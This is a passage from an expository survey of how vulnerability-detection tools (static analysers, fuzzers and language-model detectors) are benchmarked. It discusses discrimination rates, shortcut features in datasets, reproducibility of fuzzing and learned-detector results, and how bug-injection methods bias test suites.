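| Partial | A related problem at a key step of the trace |
| Alternate | The same bug on a different branch of the program |
| Match | The full trace leading to the bug |

The last three ratings counted as finding the bug. One test program was Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. NIST's copy had 49 real bugs and 26 that the team added. The table shows three of the anonymised tools.

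| Tool | Partial | Match | Bugs found (of 75) | Found, with no warning on the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | 8 | 13 | 7 |
| E | 3 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| F | 11 | 1 | 12 | 12 |

Tools E and F both have 16% recall, but E reported the full trace for nine bugs and F for only one. A developer using F would have much more left to work out.

The method can still fail if several bugs share a sink. In SQLite, a database program, four of the added bugs ended in the same function. Some tools reported a bug in that function without giving a trace, so the analysts couldn't tell which of the four the tools had found. NIST suggests giving each bug its own copy of the function.

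### The discrimination rate

A tool can report the right type of flaw in the right place with little analysis. *Evaluating Bug Finders* describes a tool that reports every call to a dangerous function, whether or not the program uses it safely. Such a tool will be right wherever the call is unsafe.

Paired test cases, each with a flawed version and a fixed one, help check whether a tool was right for the right reason. The discrimination rate is the share of pairs in which the tool flags the flaw in the flawed version and does not report it in the fixed one. In a suite of 100 pairs, a tool that flags everything has a discrimination rate of 0%. A tool that flags 60 of the flawed versions, and also the fixed versions of ten of those 60, has a rate of 50%.

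| | Flags everything | Flags 60 flawed and 10 fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100/100 = 100% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Precision | 100/200 = 50% | 60/70 = 86% |
| Discrimination rate | 0/100 = 0% | (60 − 10)/100 = 50% |

The useless tool gets 50% precision only because the suite has as many flawed versions as fixed ones. In real software, where safe code far outnumbers flawed code, its precision would be close to zero.

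Discrimination and trace matching measure different things, as the Wireshark results show. Tool F rarely reported a full trace, but it did not flag the fixed version of any bug it found. Tool D still flagged six fixed versions. Only five of its finds were partial, so it must have reported the full trace of at least one bug and still flagged the fixed version.

The measure depends on the flawed and fixed versions being identical except for the flaw. For the database attacks in Sakai, a learning-management system, the flawed code used the method createStatement and the fixed code used prepareStatement, so a tool could get a perfect discrimination rate by flagging every use of createStatement. Delaitre and colleagues recognised the problem and thought it might explain the high rates on Sakai, where tools that found anything scored between 40% and 67%, compared with 8% to 20% on Wireshark. In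 a better pair, both versions would use createStatement and the fixed one would filter the input first.

Machine-learning papers call the same measure pairwise accuracy. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, point out that guessing can raise it. Suppose a model flags each function with probability p without looking at it. The chance of flagging the flawed version and clearing the fixed one is p(1 − p), so a coin toss (p = 0.5) scores 25%. But the model is equally likely to get the pair backwards. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones, so a blind guesser's net score averages zero for any p.

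### Whether one function is enough to judge

Checking a tool's reason makes sense only if the test case contains enough information to support one. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, doubted that most machine-learning benchmarks meet this condition. They surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published in leading software-engineering and security venues between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, the task was to say whether a function, shown by itself, contains a vulnerability.

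Risse and colleagues then examined the 151 functions they had confirmed as vulnerable in their audit of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. They found that a reader could not establish any of the vulnerabilities from the function alone.

One example is a function from a machine-learning library that divides by an argument called num_splits. If a caller passes zero, the program crashes. But every caller might check for zero first, and the function's own code doesn't show whether they do. Nearly all of the 151 cases depended on an argument like this one or on the behaviour of another function.

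The researchers also took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded with 82. Across both groups, the function's code alone was not enough to determine whether it was vulnerable in 233 of 241 cases, or 97%.

This is strong evidence against treating the labels as facts about isolated functions. The result for the secure functions is weaker evidence, because an inventive reviewer can imagine a harmful caller for much ordinary code. A function by itself can still contain some evidence. One that divides by an unchecked argument is more likely to cause a crash than one that checks it first, so a good detector could beat chance without seeing the callers, though it could not be right nearly every time.

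### High scores from shallow features

Some detectors score as if they were right nearly every time. To see how that might happen, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier that received only the number of times each word appeared in a function, without their order. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares its F1 scores with the best published ones.

| Dataset | Word counts only | Best published detector |
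|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 86% | 96% |
| Devign | 62% | 68% |
| DiverseVul | 11% | 48% |

The classifier must have used shortcut features, which are properties that correlate with a label in the dataset but do not make code vulnerable. Shortcuts are enough to score close to the best on BigVul and Devign, but not on DiverseVul, at least when the shortcuts are word counts.

Risse and colleagues did not prove that the published detectors use shortcuts too. They acknowledge this in their results, although they claim in their introduction that the detectors do. Similar scores are not enough to prove it, because two methods can reach them in different ways.

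Risse and colleagues upheld only 39% of the "vulnerable" labels they checked in BigVul. A perfect detector would flag exactly those functions, so against the original labels it would have 100% precision but 39% recall, for an F1 score of about 56%. A detector with an F1 score of 96% must therefore be reproducing many of the wrong labels. It has learned something about which functions BigVul's makers labelled vulnerable, but the score doesn't show which features it uses.

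Better labels don't remove the problem. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) used PrimeVul, whose labels are far more accurate. They computed 23 simple measures of each function, such as the number of loops, local variables and "goto" statements, and trained a classifier on these alone. Its F1 score was 20.3%. UniXcoder, the best of five language models they trained on the same data, reached 20.7%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Random guessing scored 4.4%.

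The number of local variables alone was enough to reach more than 90% of the classifier's score, plausibly because long, complicated functions offer more opportunities for mistakes. Function size may therefore be a sign of risk, but a developer can't use it to identify what is wrong.

Weissberg and colleagues went further than Risse and colleagues by testing whether the language models rely on such measures. For each function, they retrieved the versions just before and after it in the project's history and checked how well changes in the 23 measures predicted changes in a model's output. The measures explained 42% of the variation for UniXcoder, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul, but almost none for the two larger models, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2.

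The paper calls the result for the three smaller models a causal dependence, which seems a little strong. A real commit changes both what the code does and how many variables it has, and the models may be reacting to either. The paper acknowledges that confounders like this could inflate the estimate. It also suggests that the larger models may use other simple features, because they did no better at the task, but it doesn't identify any.

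These two studies are stronger evidence against the suites than against the tools. If counting words or variables scores about as well as the best detector, a high score on that suite is not evidence that a detector is identifying the vulnerabilities themselves. Any new suite should include a baseline like this, especially since Weissberg and colleagues' classifier takes only ten minutes to train. But neither study shows that a particular tool would fail on a better test. Most of the models in the second study were small by current standards and trained specifically to classify functions, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that can read the whole program.

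### Whether pairs, context and explanations repair the task

One reply is that the task can be fixed by using pairs, showing the model the surrounding code, and requiring an explanation. Each change addresses a real fault, but none is enough by itself.

Pairs remove many shortcuts, because a function and its repaired version usually have almost the same words and number of variables. But a detector that sees both versions could still guess that the shorter one is vulnerable. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's collection, the repaired function was longer in 87.5% of pairs, since repairs usually add a check.

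Cichoń and Dmitruk gave single functions from 1,000 pairs to 68 language models. These are the results for four of them.

| Model | Correct pairs | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 59.0% |
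| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 67.2% |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 score but the fewest correct pairs. It flagged both versions in 82% of pairs, and a tool that flagged everything would get an F1 of 66.7%. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, appears to beat Claude Opus 4.8 on correct pairs, but it also got many more pairs backwards. For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was too close to zero to distinguish from guessing.

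Pairs improve the measurement, but they can't supply information the tool is missing. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that poor results like these come from withholding the context. In one of its examples, a function stores a message's length in a variable too small for long messages, and the patch enlarges the variable. GPT-4o still called the patched function vulnerable, because the function calls erealloc to obtain memory and doesn't check whether the call failed. The objection was reasonable, since GPT-4o had not seen erealloc's code, but the danger doesn't exist because erealloc ends the program when it fails.

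Li and colleagues built a dataset of 2,000 pairs with the relevant surrounding code. The best of the 13 models they tested, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models had a lot of help that an auditor wouldn't have with an unfamiliar program. The prompt described the type of weakness to look for and marked the relevant statements with the comment "potential".

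One of their two scoring modes is also very lenient. If a model raises an alarm on a fixed function but gives a reason unrelated to the original flaw, the alarm counts as a correct "not vulnerable". A model that reported the same irrelevant flaw in every function would therefore find none of the real flaws but score perfectly on the fixed half. *From SFT to RL* (2026) similarly counts an alarm on fixed code as wrong only if it names exactly the same root cause as the original flaw. These rules are reasonable because the fixed function may contain another flaw that nobody has found, but they leave the tool's other alarms unchecked.

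More context doesn't always help. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) found that code from surrounding functions acted as noise unless the researchers had trained the model to reason about it. With that training, the paper's system reached 67.8% accuracy on PrimeVul.

Checking a tool's explanations reveals errors that yes-or-no scores miss. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 114 real vulnerabilities and their fixes, along with the surrounding code. GPT-5 compared each explanation with the known root cause. Two authors checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions and agreed with about 95% of them.

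Of 4,560 verdicts, 2,394 (52.5%) were correct, but 725 of those (30.3%) came with wrong reasoning. In one case from the paper, a call to strncpy, a function that copies text, made the program read outside a buffer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the code vulnerable, which a yes-or-no benchmark would count as correct, but it attributed the flaw to a later call to sprintf and described the use of strncpy as "good practice".

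Even the best models handled both versions of a pair correctly, with the right reason for the flawed one, less than 30% of the time. The 30.3% figure does not apply to all language models. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), human reviewers gave Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations full marks in 93.6% of evaluations. The figures from the two studies are not directly comparable because the studies used different models, code and marking schemes.

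The scoring rule determines how heavily a tool is penalised for a wrong explanation. *SecVulEval* (2025) uses two scores. A model that flags a vulnerable function for the wrong reason gets a true positive on the function-level score but a false negative on the statement-level score, which requires both the right statements and the right reasoning. Reporting both scores shows the gap between flagging vulnerable functions and correctly identifying why they are vulnerable.

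Risse and colleagues suggest a more promising approach, which is to ask the tool for the conditions under which a function would be vulnerable, or for a working test that demonstrates the flaw. In the division example, the tool could report that the function crashes if a caller passes zero. That is true whatever the callers do, and someone can then check whether any caller passes zero.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, which Böhme co-wrote, tests the first suggestion. Its tool, CREED, reads one function and reports possible flaws with their causes and conditions. A report counts as a match only if both the causes and the conditions agree with the vulnerability's public description and patch. CREED found 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities, five more than the next-best tool, and made fewer reports per vulnerability found.

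Even so, it made 7.9 reports for each known vulnerability it found. An auditor would have to read them all, but some of the other reports may describe real problems, so this figure is an upper limit on the wasted effort.

### A correct explanation may not be the cause

Rigour also requires that the reasons a tool gives be the ones that led to its verdict. A conventional static analyser's explanation is closely connected to its verdict, because the trace it prints comes from the analysis that triggered the warning. A language model generates both as text, and nothing guarantees that the reasons it gives are the ones that determined its answer.

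A model's verdict sometimes contradicts its own analysis. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked models to begin with a one-line verdict and then justify it. One modified version of the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote "vulnerable" for both functions in 99% of pairs. When other models read its full analyses, they agreed with that verdict only about two-thirds of the time. In many of the remaining cases, the model had apparently argued that the code was safe.

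A subtler test is to change parts of the code that shouldn't affect the tool's answer. Lu and colleagues took 100 small programs from Juliet and removed comments and names that gave away the answer. They then renamed variables, added code that never runs and made other changes that didn't alter what the programs did. With a basic prompt, the average F1 score for correct reasoning fell from 53% on the original programs to 27% on the rewritten ones. Many of the correct explanations evidently depended on how the code looked.

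A suite can combine this test with pairs of code samples. If a model says that a missing check makes the code vulnerable, adding the check should change its verdict, and renaming a variable should not. Passing both tests would show that the verdict depends on the flaw the explanation names, but not that the model reached the verdict by the steps it wrote down. Lu and colleagues' grader doesn't test that either, because it compares only the root cause and can accept an explanation whose intermediate steps are wrong.

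## What must be fixed for an evaluation to be repeated

A developer who reads that a tool found 80% of the flaws in a suite needs to know whether it would find 80% again. Mitra and Ranganath call an evaluation reproducible if others can repeat it and get the same results. In practice, researchers do three different things under that name, and a result can pass one of these checks and fail another:

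- Repeating a run: the same people run the same tool on the same test cases, with the same set-up.
- Reproducing a result: other people use the original code and data and get the published figure.
- Replicating a finding: somebody checks whether it holds on new test cases.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose artefacts (code, data and scripts) pass inspection. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines the first two terms in much the same way. Its third term differs slightly, because for ACM a replication uses artefacts that the new group developed independently. Studies of vulnerability detectors generally use "replication" to mean a test on new data, which is the sense used here. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, so a "replicated" badge from 2019 means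 what a "reproduced" badge means now.

What has to stay fixed depends on which of the three somebody is attempting.

| Item | Repeating a run | Reproducing a result | Replicating on new test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-case files | Same files | Same files, checked against published hashes | New files, with their own published hashes |
| Platform version | Same | Same | Stated, and one for which the new labels are true |
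| Tool version and settings | Same | Same, including the defaults | Same, since the finding is about this tool |
| Time and hardware limits | Same | Same, or as close as possible | Same for each test case |
| Random seeds | Same, to get identical output | Several different ones | Several different ones |
| Scoring code | Same | Same | Same rules |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so two people can confirm they have the same file by comparing hashes. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and the same seed produces the same sequence of "random" choices. Keeping the seed the same between runs helps an experimenter track down a fault. Anyone checking a published result should vary the seed, because a score that appears with only one seed is due to luck.

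### Platforms, tool versions and containers

A label can become false when the platform changes, even if the test case stays the same. For example, Mitra and Ranganath's service-hijacking flaw disappeared with Android 7.0. Many DroidBench test cases treat writing sensitive data to a log file as a leak, which was reasonable when apps could read each other's logs. Since Android 4.1, an app can read only its own. DroidBench doesn't list the Android versions its test cases apply to, so a tester can't tell from the suite whether a tool that reports no leak is wrong.

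Tools change as well. In *New Version, New Answer*, Reinhold, Weber and colleagues studied cve-bin-tool, which looks for known vulnerabilities in compiled programs, and cwe-checker, which looks for types of weakness. They ran several versions of each on 660 programs from Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. They expected some variation, but describe the number and size of the changes in the results between versions as substantial. A paper that names a tool without its version therefore omits a detail that can change the results considerably.

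Containers make much of this easier to fix. A container packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs, so it runs in the same software environment on another machine. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of fuzzing research, recommend using Docker, a common container system, where feasible, and stating the exact version of every fuzzer and every program under test. But containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, and fuzzers running side by side can slow one another down when they use it. Schloegel and colleagues suggest separate virtual machines for such cases. A tool with a time limit may still find less on an older machine, because neither containers nor virtual machines compensate for a slower processor.

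Even with everything fixed, a tool may give different results from one run to the next. This is normal for fuzzers, but it also happens with static analysers, which might be expected to be consistent. *An Extensive Empirical Study of Nondeterministic Behavior in Static Analysis Tools* (2025) examined 12 popular open-source tools and found that developers had encountered the problem in seven of them. Earlier work, *An Empirical Study of Nondeterministic Behavior and Its Causes in Static Analysis*, detected inconsistent results in 11 configurations of FlowDroid and Soot, a framework for analysing Java and Android programs. It makes sense to run any tool at least twice before assuming that one run is enough.

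### How far two runs can differ

Suppose a suite contains 40 flaws and a tool has an even chance of finding each one in any given run. On average it finds 20. If each find is independent of the others, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is

√(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √10 ≈ 3.2 flaws

The recall of a single run has a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. The difference between two runs varies more, with a standard deviation of √20 ≈ 4.5 flaws, because both runs fluctuate. Two runs will differ by at least four flaws, or ten percentage points, 43% of the time. A developer who runs the tool once before and once after changing it could easily report a ten-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

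Averaging over n runs divides the standard deviation by √n, so it falls to one flaw with ten runs and to about 0.6 with 30.

The average score doesn't show how much a tool's results vary between runs. On a benchmark with 40 flaws, a tool that always finds the same 20 has 50% recall on every run. One that finds each flaw independently 90% of the time has a standard deviation of 1.9 flaws. Real fuzzers can vary more because their finds aren't independent. If one lucky input gets past a check on the file format, the fuzzer can then reach every flaw behind that check. Evaluators therefore need to measure each tool's variation and report it with the average.

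### What fuzzing papers left out

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. Seventeen papers didn't mention how many times they had run each fuzzer, which the review took to mean one run. Of the 15 that reported several runs, 12 gave no measure of variation.

"Evaluating Fuzz Testing" used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare AFL, a widely used fuzzer, with AFLFast, a variant of it. The experiments generally ran each configuration at least 30 times, for 24 hours each time. On nm, a program that lists the names defined in a compiled program, one AFL run produced just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run about 800. But the medians over 30 runs were 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast, so anyone who had seen only those two runs would have wrongly concluded that AFL produced more crashing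 inputs.

The results also depended on the starting files and the time limit. A fuzzer makes its inputs by altering one or more starting files. Fuzzing papers call these files "seeds" too, though they are unrelated to random seeds. These are the median numbers of crashing inputs for nm.

| Starting files | Time | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One empty file | 24 hours | 448 | 1,239 |
| One small valid file | 24 hours | 23 | 24 |
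| Three sampled files | 6 hours | 0 | 4 |
| Three sampled files | 24 hours | 14 | 8 |

AFLFast is far ahead in the first row, level in the second and behind in the last. A paper could honestly report any one of these results, but a reader could not reproduce it without the starting files and the time limit.

The scoring code matters just as much. Many papers count "unique" crashes, and the fuzzer AFL treats two crashes as different if the inputs took different routes through the program. Klees and colleagues checked this count on the program cxxfilt by applying all the later patches and seeing which crashes each one stopped. Nine patches stopped all 57,142 "unique" crashes.

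Six years later, Schloegel and colleagues examined a random sample of 150 fuzzing papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. There had been some progress. Only 21 of the 150 failed to state the number of runs, a much smaller share than Klees and colleagues had found. Other gaps remained:

| Shortcoming | Share of the 150 papers |
|---|---|
| No measure of uncertainty | 73% |
| No statistical test | 63% |
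| Fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment | 55% |
| Starting files not disclosed | 50% |
| Number of processor cores not stated | 25% |

Too few runs can make a statistical test useless. With three runs per fuzzer, the test these papers generally use can never confirm a difference at the usual 5% level. Even if every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other, that result would happen by chance one time in ten.

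### Eight attempts to reproduce a fuzzer's results

Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce results from eight of the papers, and could not fully confirm the claims of any. They had picked papers whose evaluations caught their attention, so the eight are not representative and give little evidence of how often fuzzing results fail. The eight papers are more useful as examples of what goes wrong.

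| Fuzzer | Published result | Result of the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzJIT | Covered 16% to 33% more code than its rival Fuzzilli | Covered 2% to 12% less |
| DARWIN | Highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs | Highest on 4 of 18 |
| MemLock | Crashes in the program flex | Crashes only with an artificially low memory limit that the paper didn't mention |
| Firm-AFL | Results on 11 targets | Firm-AFL ran on eight, with partial agreement |
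| SoFi | Vulnerabilities in several programs | Parts of the code were missing, so no run was possible |

The causes were often impossible to establish afterwards. Schloegel and colleagues suspected that FuzzJIT's developers had compared it with an outdated version of Fuzzilli, but the developers didn't reply. DARWIN's paper reported poor results for the rival tool MOpt, which did much better in the repeated experiment. The original comparison had used a modified MOpt that DARWIN's developers never published.

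A sixth fuzzer, PolyFuzz, came with 58 starting files for one test, while its rival got 39. PolyFuzz's files reached 814 connections between pieces of code before any fuzzing began, compared with 218 for the rival's. The developers said they had given every fuzzer the same files in the published experiment, but they hadn't kept those files, so nobody can check this claim.

The scoring program can affect a result. When Schloegel and colleagues measured coverage with FishFuzz's own version of the scoring program, FishFuzz covered 8.4% more of cxxfilt than a rival did. That version also counted code that FishFuzz's developers had added to check for memory errors. With a standard version, the lead shrank to 1.7%.

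FuzzJIT and FishFuzz had "functional" artefact badges, and MemLock had a "reusable" one. These badges are evidence that the software runs, but not that it produces the published numbers. Two of the conferences also offered to check the numbers, but only 16 of 57 eligible papers passed.

### Reproducing detectors that learn from data

Repeating an evaluation of a learned detector also requires fixing the training data and the trained model. Nong, Sharma and colleagues, in *Open Science in Software Engineering*, searched for every deep-learning vulnerability detector published by October 2020 and found 55. They could obtain the code and data for only 14 (25.5%), even after emailing the authors up to three times. The few authors who explained why said they were applying for patents, were still developing the tool or had lost the files.

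Eleven of the 14 tools worked on C or C++ programs, and Nong and colleagues got eight of these to run. They counted a result as reproduced if its F1 score was within 1% of the published one, and as weakly reproduced if within 5%. Seven of the eight tools passed, including all five with adequate instructions. The test was rather generous, because they ran each tool five times and kept the score closest to the published figure. A pass therefore shows that a tool can come close to its published score, but not that it usually does.

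Replication was much less successful when Nong and colleagues tested the seven tools on 61,603 code samples from nine open-source projects, 1,471 of them vulnerable. Only one tool matched its published score as originally trained, and only two did after retraining on the new data. The highest F1 score was 52%. One reason was that four of the tools couldn't process some or all of the new code. Another was that the published scores of four tools came from tests on artificial code, or on datasets with a far higher share of vulnerable samples than real software has. Rerunning a tool on its original data can't reveal this problem.

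In September 2026, *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* repeated the exercise for a newer kind of detector. These systems search a collection of known vulnerabilities for entries that resemble the code under test, then give a language model both the entries and the code. Of 31 published studies, 12 (39%) had public artefacts, and only six had artefacts complete enough to run. Availability seems to have improved since the survey by Nong and colleagues, although the two studies used different criteria.

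Four of the six systems had published results with at least one open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. The researchers ran each of these four systems three times, averaged the scores and used the same 1% and 5% limits.

| System | How closely the scores matched |
|---|---|
| Llama-VD | Nearly all within 1% |
| Vul-RAG | Pairwise accuracy and recall within 1%, precision off by 2.5% |
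| SVD-Bench | Off by more than 5% for Python and Java, closer on some JavaScript scores |
| LLM4Vuln | Off by more than 5%, but with substitute models |

SVD-Bench is an example of a result that is repeatable but not reproducible. It uses a fixed random seed, and all three runs gave identical scores, but one model's recall on Python code was 20%, compared with a published 52%. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and the study didn't establish the cause.

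LLM4Vuln's result is weaker evidence against the original work. The original used GPT-4.1, a proprietary OpenAI model, to write summaries and judge answers. The researchers who repeated the evaluation wanted to use only open-weight models, so they replaced GPT-4.1 with two smaller ones. They acknowledge that this made a different score likely.

The 1% and 5% limits are also very strict for small suites. Two single runs of the 40-flaw tool described earlier would differ by more than 5% about four times in five, even if nothing had changed. Because the limits are relative, a difference of one percentage point is a 10% deviation for a system that scores 10%. A better limit would be based on how much a tool's score varies between runs.

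### The same detectors on one dataset

*Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* then tested five of the six systems on PrimeVul's paired functions, using 22 open-weight models with roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters. It left out the sixth, LLM4Vuln, because that system relies on GPT-4.1. The table gives the five systems' pairwise accuracy (the discrimination rate).

| System | Average with the same five models | Average with its own best five models | Best single model |
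|---|---|---|---|
| Vul-RAG | 20% | 21% | 22% |
| VulTriage | 12% | 12% | 21% |
| SVD-Bench | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Llama-VD | 8% | 14% | 15% |
| GRACE | 3% | 13% | 17% |

Vul-RAG ranks first in every column, but the order of the other systems depends on the models. GRACE ranks last with the shared models and third when each system uses its best one. An evaluation should therefore also fix the model's name and version, since changing the model can matter more than changing the system around it.

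None of the systems reached the 25% expected from random guessing. These are poor scores, although the systems may still have done better than guessing, since the study doesn't report how many pairs they got backwards. Llama-VD's results had reproduced almost perfectly on its original data, but its best score here was 15%, which is another sign that reproducing a result and replicating it are very different tests.

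VulTriage had a published score of 34% on the same dataset with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its best score here was 21%, and only five of the 22 models gave answers in the required format often enough for the researchers to score them. These results show that VulTriage's prompts work much less well with smaller open-weight models, but the published score could still be correct.

The collection of known vulnerabilities must also be kept fixed. LLM4Vuln's paper reports that its collection covers 86 types of weakness, but the published code contains 92. With Vul-RAG, the researchers kept the same detecting model and used it to rewrite the collection, which GPT-3.5 had originally written. Pairwise accuracy on Vul-RAG's own dataset rose from 23% to 36%. Using a random 75% of the original collection also gave a better score than using all of it. Anyone who rebuilds the collection from a paper's description,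 rather than downloading the original, could therefore get quite different results.

Even with a collection built from the test cases themselves, so that the right entry was always available, average pairwise accuracy on PrimeVul rose to only 51%. Individual models ranged from 13% to 73%.

### Answer lists that change during the test

Sometimes the ground truth changes from day to day. Dependency scanners check which third-party packages a program uses and report any with known vulnerabilities. The correct answers come from public databases, which maintainers revise constantly. If an entry appears halfway through an evaluation, tools tested later may seem better or worse for that reason alone.

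Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*, devised a check for this. They took their answers from OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source packages. Their list had 1,000 entries, each linking a vulnerability to an exact version of a package, with 250 from each of four package systems for languages such as Python and JavaScript. The procedure was:

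1. Build the answer list from the live database and compute its hash.
2. Run all the tools twice on the same packages, and record a hash of each tool's output.
3. Build the answer list again and compute its hash.
4. If the two answer-list hashes differ, or any tool failed to run, discard everything and start again.

The accepted run took about four and a half hours on 28 March 2026. The answer list had the same hash before and after, and each of the five tools and services gave identical output both times.

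Matching hashes show that the list was stable, but not that it was correct. OSV may not have recorded every genuine vulnerability yet, so Mandl and colleagues describe reports that aren't on the list as false positives relative to the ground truth. Their significance tests combine the two identical runs, which counts every verdict twice and makes the differences between tools look more certain than they are.

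They published the exact answer list they used and a program that builds a new one from the current database. Researchers need the archived list to reproduce the original scores, and they can use a new list to replicate the study on current vulnerabilities. Even with the archived list, an exact repeat may be impossible, because some of the products tested, such as the commercial scanner Snyk, look up vulnerabilities in databases on their owners' servers, and those databases will have changed since March 2026.

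### Models that change or disappear

Language models that run on a company's servers pose a worse version of the same problem. The company can alter or withdraw a model without notice, and outsiders can't hash it to check that it hasn't changed. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and Sekerak, 2025) reviews 640 papers and sorts reproducibility problems into seven categories: the model itself, code, data, documentation, environment, versions and legal access.

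Evaluations of commercial language models have a poor record of reproducibility so far. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Fucci, 2025) considered 85 articles about language models from two leading conferences in 2024. Eighteen of them used OpenAI's models and had published artefacts, but only five of these were complete enough to run. None of the five fully reproduced. Two seemed to reproduce in part, and three did not seem to reproduce at all. The sample is small and covers software engineering in general, not only security. Changes to the models may have caused the failures, but so could missing settings or ordinary random variation.

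An evaluator who has to use a hosted model can still make parts of the evaluation repeatable. Recording the exact model name, run dates, full prompts and settings takes almost no effort. Saving every raw response is more valuable, because other people can then rerun the scoring code and check it for mistakes, even after the model is no longer available. Running an open-weight model on the same test cases adds a result that others can reproduce. A newer hosted model is a poor substitute for the original because it may behave differently and may have seen the test cases in training.

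## How a suite can favour one technique or one vendor

An evaluation can give the same result every time and still favour one tool. Bias can enter through the choice of test cases, the labels, the scoring rules or the effort spent running each tool. Much of this bias is unintentional, because suite builders usually know one kind of tool best and write test cases for the problems that kind of tool has.

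### Test cases built around one technique

DroidBench came out of the work on FlowDroid, the static taint analyser for Android. Mitra and Ranganath object that its test cases concentrate on the hard points of taint analysis. One is field sensitivity. Suppose an app stores the phone's location and a greeting in two fields of the same object, then sends only the greeting over the internet. An analyser that marks the whole object as sensitive raises a false alarm, while one that marks each field separately correctly reports nothing. Another is how many levels of nested fields an analyser follows before it stops to save time.

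Collections of data leaks are sensible tests for choosing between two taint analysers, but they are a poor way to compare taint analysis with other techniques. A tool that looks for components left open to other apps would find little to report in such a collection, however good the tool was.

Mitra and Ranganath consider AndroZoo and PlayDrone, two large collections of apps from app stores, neutral between tools because nobody picked the apps to suit one. Neither collection records which apps are vulnerable, though AndroZoo does supply analysis tools' verdicts on whether each app is malicious. Using those verdicts as ground truth would reintroduce bias, because the labels would favour detectors that work like those tools.

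### How injected bugs suit some tools

Bug injection can put many known flaws into a large program, but the injector's method affects which tools can find them. Pewny and Holz (2016), in *EvilCoder*, describe an injector that weakens a program's existing defences:

1. It looks for sensitive operations, such as a call to memcpy, which copies a given number of bytes.
2. It traces the data controlling that operation backwards until it reaches something a user controls, such as a file.
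3. It looks along the path for checks that would stop the program if the data were dangerous.
4. It disables a check, choosing at random among several ways of doing so.

In the EvilCoder example, a program reads a length from a file, stops if the length exceeds 256, and otherwise copies that many bytes into a 256-byte buffer. EvilCoder adds a condition that can never be true to the check, so the program accepts any length.

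EvilCoder relies on static analysis, so it can place a bug only where static analysis can follow the data. Pointers often make that difficult, because a program can reach the same memory under several names. Static analysers are most likely to miss flaws where the data is hard to follow, and a suite made with EvilCoder will contain few such flaws. Delaitre and colleagues also warn that EvilCoder's method may bias evaluations of static analysers.

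Fuzzers have the opposite problem. EvilCoder doesn't supply inputs that trigger its bugs, and some of the bugs may be impossible to trigger, so a fuzzer would lose points for missing them. Pewny and Holz showed that EvilCoder can create a real vulnerability by having it disable the check that had fixed a known buffer overflow in the image library libpng, but this one example is little evidence that its other bugs can be triggered.

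The EvilCoder paper concedes that a tool could find the bugs by modelling how EvilCoder inserts them, but argues that any detector ought to find flaws that a program can insert automatically. That is a reasonable argument for using the bugs as a minimum requirement, but not for ranking tools by them.

*LAVA*, by Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, uses dynamic analysis to insert bugs into a program. It runs the program on a sample input and tracks every byte of that input. It looks for bytes that the program reads but barely uses, and for a later operation that those bytes could corrupt. It then adds code that makes the operation go out of bounds if the bytes have a particular value. Each bug comes with an input that triggers it.

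The form of the trigger can decide which tool wins. Four bytes have 2³² possible values, or about 4.3 billion, so a fuzzer that has to guess them all at once will almost never succeed. If a program with the same flaw compared the bytes one at a time, a fuzzer that detects when new code runs could guess them separately, in at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues point this out and recommend varying the triggers, although their prototype did not.

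Their first experiment shows how much the trigger matters. They put bugs into a small program called file and gave each tool five hours per bug. One tool was a fuzzer, and the other used symbolic execution, which treats the input as a set of unknowns and solves for values that lead to a bug. Each row of the table covers 10 to 14 bugs.

| Number of values that trigger the bug | Found by the fuzzer | Found by symbolic execution |
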